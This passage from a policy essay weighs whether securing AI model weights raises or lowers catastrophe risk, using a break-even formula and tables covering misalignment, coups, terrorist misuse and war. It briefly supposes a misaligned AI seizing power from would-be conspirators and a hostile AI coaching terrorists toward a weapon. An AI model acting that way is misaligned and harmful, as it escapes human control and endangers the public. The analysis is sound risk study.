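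The dangers of a coup and of misalignment also overlap. In an online discussion of AI-enabled coups, one participant argued that conspirators would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily keep people in control of it while it did so. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. Limits on what a company's leaders can do with a model would reduce both dangers.

### Misuse by small groups

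Preventing model theft helps most against terrorists and criminals, who cannot train a leading model themselves and are much easier to keep out than a state. But Kokotajlo ranks misuse by these groups last of the five dangers he discusses, below mass unemployment. He expects defenders with more money and better AI to stop most such attacks. The exception is biological weapons, because one terrorist with a good enough pathogen might be very hard or impossible to stop.

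Participants in the discussion of Levin's example disagreed about whether this exception should influence security decisions. Habryka doubted that a small group could do much with a stolen model, because dangerous uses might need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which would be hard to hide. But he said he was quite confused about how much those uses would cost. Another participant replied that a group would only need to extract the recipe for a weapon, which would take very little computing, and that it would no longer need the model afterwards.

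RAND's estimate of running costs supports the reply, since it implies that ten million tokens of advice would cost under $50. A group would still have to find materials and do difficult laboratory work to make a weapon, but the cost of computing would not stop it.

Habryka's main objection was that biological risks were vastly smaller than the risk of extinction from AGI, so they hardly affected his calculations. He argued that killing everyone with a pathogen would take extensive planning, and that few people want to die. If an AI could do it, he expected the attempt to come from systems running on the world's largest computing clusters, years before anyone managed it with leaked weights on a few machines.

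The other participant agreed that AI systems using people were a greater danger than people using AI systems, and that a terrorist group was unlikely to end civilisation in the roughly three years he expected before AGI. But he said a hostile AI might persuade such a group to act and tell it how to make a weapon. He also pointed out that delaying AGI does little to stop people from making weapons with existing AI, so any plan for delay must address that threat too.

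This last point is stronger than the rest, because it means biological risk matters more if caution succeeds. If existing models created, for illustration, a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophic biological attack, the total risk over three years would be 1.5%, which someone who thinks AGI will probably kill everyone could reasonably ignore. Over the ten years of Plan A, it would be 4.9%, about a third of the 15% chance of catastrophe that Kokotajlo cites for the plan. Someone working for a long slowdown should therefore count biological risk, even if someone expecting a short race does not.

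The protection needed here is fairly modest. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop well-funded terrorists, and moving up to SL5 would mainly keep out states. In discussing merging AI projects, Forethought makes the related point that better security would leave fewer groups able to steal the weights, but that China has the skill and motive to keep trying.

Companies can also undo this protection by publishing similar models. If the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, as AISI estimated, keeping a closed model secure delays criminals by about that long. Barnett and Scher expect developers to keep publishing highly capable models if governments don't intervene. They doubt that better defences would make up for this, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. A reader who mainly fears misuse should therefore want decent security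 at every company and limits on which models companies may publish. Such limits don't require an agreement to slow down AI development.

### War

A state may start a war because it expects to be much weaker later. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could create this fear. AI might find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. Either would threaten the opponent's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even if a superintelligence designed them. Other analysts argue that spies would soon copy any advantage. But leaders who believed in the danger might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

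If espionage makes advantages temporary, successful security removes one reason for a weaker state to wait. Kokotajlo gives the example of Russia, which might see American AI taking over its economy and worry that the same AI would soon find a way to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Russia would be left out of a deal between the United States and China unless they invited it. Better security would give Russia fewer ways to catch up while it still had its nuclear weapons.

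Some kinds of security should make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. It would overestimate its strength, while its opponent would know about the compromise, and both might expect to win. They also worry that states will let AI make nuclear decisions, much as the Soviet Union partly automated its launch system. Protecting military AI from tampering would reduce these dangers without requiring a country to hide how advanced its civilian research is.

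The effect of a protected lead on the risk of war also depends on what the leader does with it. Forethought expects a larger American lead to reduce racing, but warns that China might respond to a merged American project by speeding up its own work or blockading Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American security campaign that looked like preparation for a final sprint could turn China into the determined rival the campaign was meant to guard against.

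Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already made a sacrifice. Security spending is also a sacrifice, but a rival can't tell from it whether the spender wants to slow down or win. If the leading country visibly limited its own AI development, its rival would have more reason to believe it wanted to slow down.

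The AI Futures Project wrote short scenarios for strategies without a deal, in which negotiations fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. The project chose that ending, so it is an expert guess about what China would refuse. Secrecy need not prevent cooperation. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly while the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project and the United States tried to stop it. But the two countries had a common enemy, and governments do not yet treat AI as one.

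### A break-even rule

Simple arithmetic shows when the direct benefit of security outweighs any damage to the chance of caution. Let R be the risk of catastrophe without a cautious strategy and C the risk with one. If the strategy has probability p, the overall risk is R − p(R − C). Suppose a security programme directly lowers the overall risk by s, perhaps by preventing thefts, but also lowers the chance of the cautious strategy by q. The overall risk then changes by q(R − C) − s, so the programme is worth having only if s is greater than q(R − C).

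According to 80,000 Hours, the *AI 2040* team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%. He gives no exact risk without Plan A, but considers loss of control more likely than not under current conditions. If we take this to mean a 55% risk of catastrophe, Plan A lowers the risk by about 40 percentage points. A security programme that cuts the chance of Plan A by two points, say from 12% to 10%, would then add about 0.8 points to the overall risk, and would have to lower the risk directly by more than that to be worthwhile.

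These figures also limit how much harm security can do by preventing Plan A. If the plan has a 5% chance of happening and security eliminates that chance, the overall risk rises by two percentage points. If the plan has a 20% chance, the risk rises by eight points. Someone who thinks an agreement is unlikely therefore has less reason to worry that security will prevent it.

The assumed 55% could be wrong in either direction. It covers only loss of control, while the 15% covers every kind of total catastrophe, so the true difference may be larger. But the alternatives to Plan A include some fairly careful ones, such as Plan B, which should be safer than the current course. Greenblatt's figures of 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E would raise the added risk from losing two points to about 1.4 percentage points. That is probably too high, because Plan E is his worst case.

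The direct benefit is harder to estimate. Suppose security has a 30% chance of preventing a theft that would have eliminated the leader's spare time. Suppose also that the leader has a 50% chance of spending that time on safety, and that doing so would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The direct benefit is then 1.5 points (0.3 × 0.5 × 10), more than the 0.8 needed to justify the programme. If the leader has only a 25% chance of using the time well, the benefit is 0.75 points, which is slightly too little. On these assumptions, the programme is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 27%.

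Security may also make the agreement safer. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance, and poorly protected weights would raise the risk of catastrophe under it from 15% to 25%, because covert projects could steal them. The overall risk is then 52%. If a security programme prevents those thefts but lowers the chance of Plan A to 8%, the overall risk falls to 51.8%, so the programme is slightly worthwhile even if it has no other benefit. Governments could try to build the protection after signing, but if that takes years, the weights would be most exposed to theft early in the agreement.

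### Three readers with different fears

The table applies the rule to three people who each worry about one catastrophe. The 15% is Kokotajlo's figure, and every other number rests on an assumption. Security lowers the chance of a cautious strategy by two points in the second-to-last column and raises it by two points in the last.

| Main fear | Risk without the strategy | Risk with it | Direct effect of security on risk | Total effect if the strategy becomes less likely | Total effect if it becomes more likely |
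|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 55% | 15% | falls by 1.5 points | falls by 0.7 | falls by 2.3 |
| Seizure of power | 30% | 10% | rises by 0.5 points | rises by 0.9 | rises by 0.1 |
| Misuse by small groups | 10% | 8% | falls by 1 point | falls by 0.96 | falls by 1.04 |

A person who fears misuse can almost ignore the effect of security on negotiations. A slowdown would do little about models that already exist, so a change of two percentage points in the chance of a slowdown changes the risk by only 0.04 percentage points. This person would oppose security only if it were nearly useless against terrorists.

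For someone who fears misalignment, the effect on the strategy matters much more. If security lowers the chance of caution by four points instead of two, it adds 1.6 points of risk through that effect, and the programme is not worthwhile. If security raises the chance of caution, perhaps because a secure laboratory is more willing to admit inspectors, it is worthwhile even with no direct benefit. It would still be worthwhile if it slowed safety research, as long as that directly raised the risk by less than 0.8 points.

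The person who fears a seizure of power assumes a programme that keeps outsiders away but leaves the company's leaders unconstrained, which raises the risk in both columns. If the company also accepted outside control of its logs and of who may start large jobs, and the programme then directly lowered the risk by one point, the overall risk would fall by 0.6 points even if the cautious strategy became less likely. The design of the programme therefore matters more to this person than how much the company spends.

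Someone who mainly fears war would find the rule hardest to use, because it is unclear whether security directly lowers that risk or raises it. A secure lead could reassure a government enough to negotiate, or it could convince a rival that it must act soon.

Most people fear more than one of these outcomes, and the rule provides no way to compare a dictatorship with extinction. Forethought asks whether one should prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, and does not claim to know the answer. A critic of its conclusion thought that AI takeover and the spread of extremely dangerous technologies might be likely and harmful enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Someone who agreed would accept a higher risk of a coup to get stronger security, and perhaps a single project. The table below shows what matters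 under each fear.

| Catastrophe | Direct effect of early security | Effect through the chance of a cautious strategy | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Protects months for safety work and helps contain the model, but may shut out experts who could find flaws | Potentially large either way, because an agreement could provide years | Whether leaders spend protected time on safety, and whether the work needs months or years |
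| Seizure of power by a few | Keeps thieves out, but also protects exclusive access | A deal that spread AI widely would help, but a leader sure of its advantage may refuse one | Whether the controls also bind the developer's own leaders |
| Misuse by small groups | Keeps dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals | Small, and a long slowdown means more years of exposure to existing models | Whether anyone can download a similar model |
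| War | Prevents hidden tampering, but may convince rivals that they can never catch up | A secure lead may encourage talks or provoke an attack | Whether rivals can check what the leader is building and believe that it will hold back |
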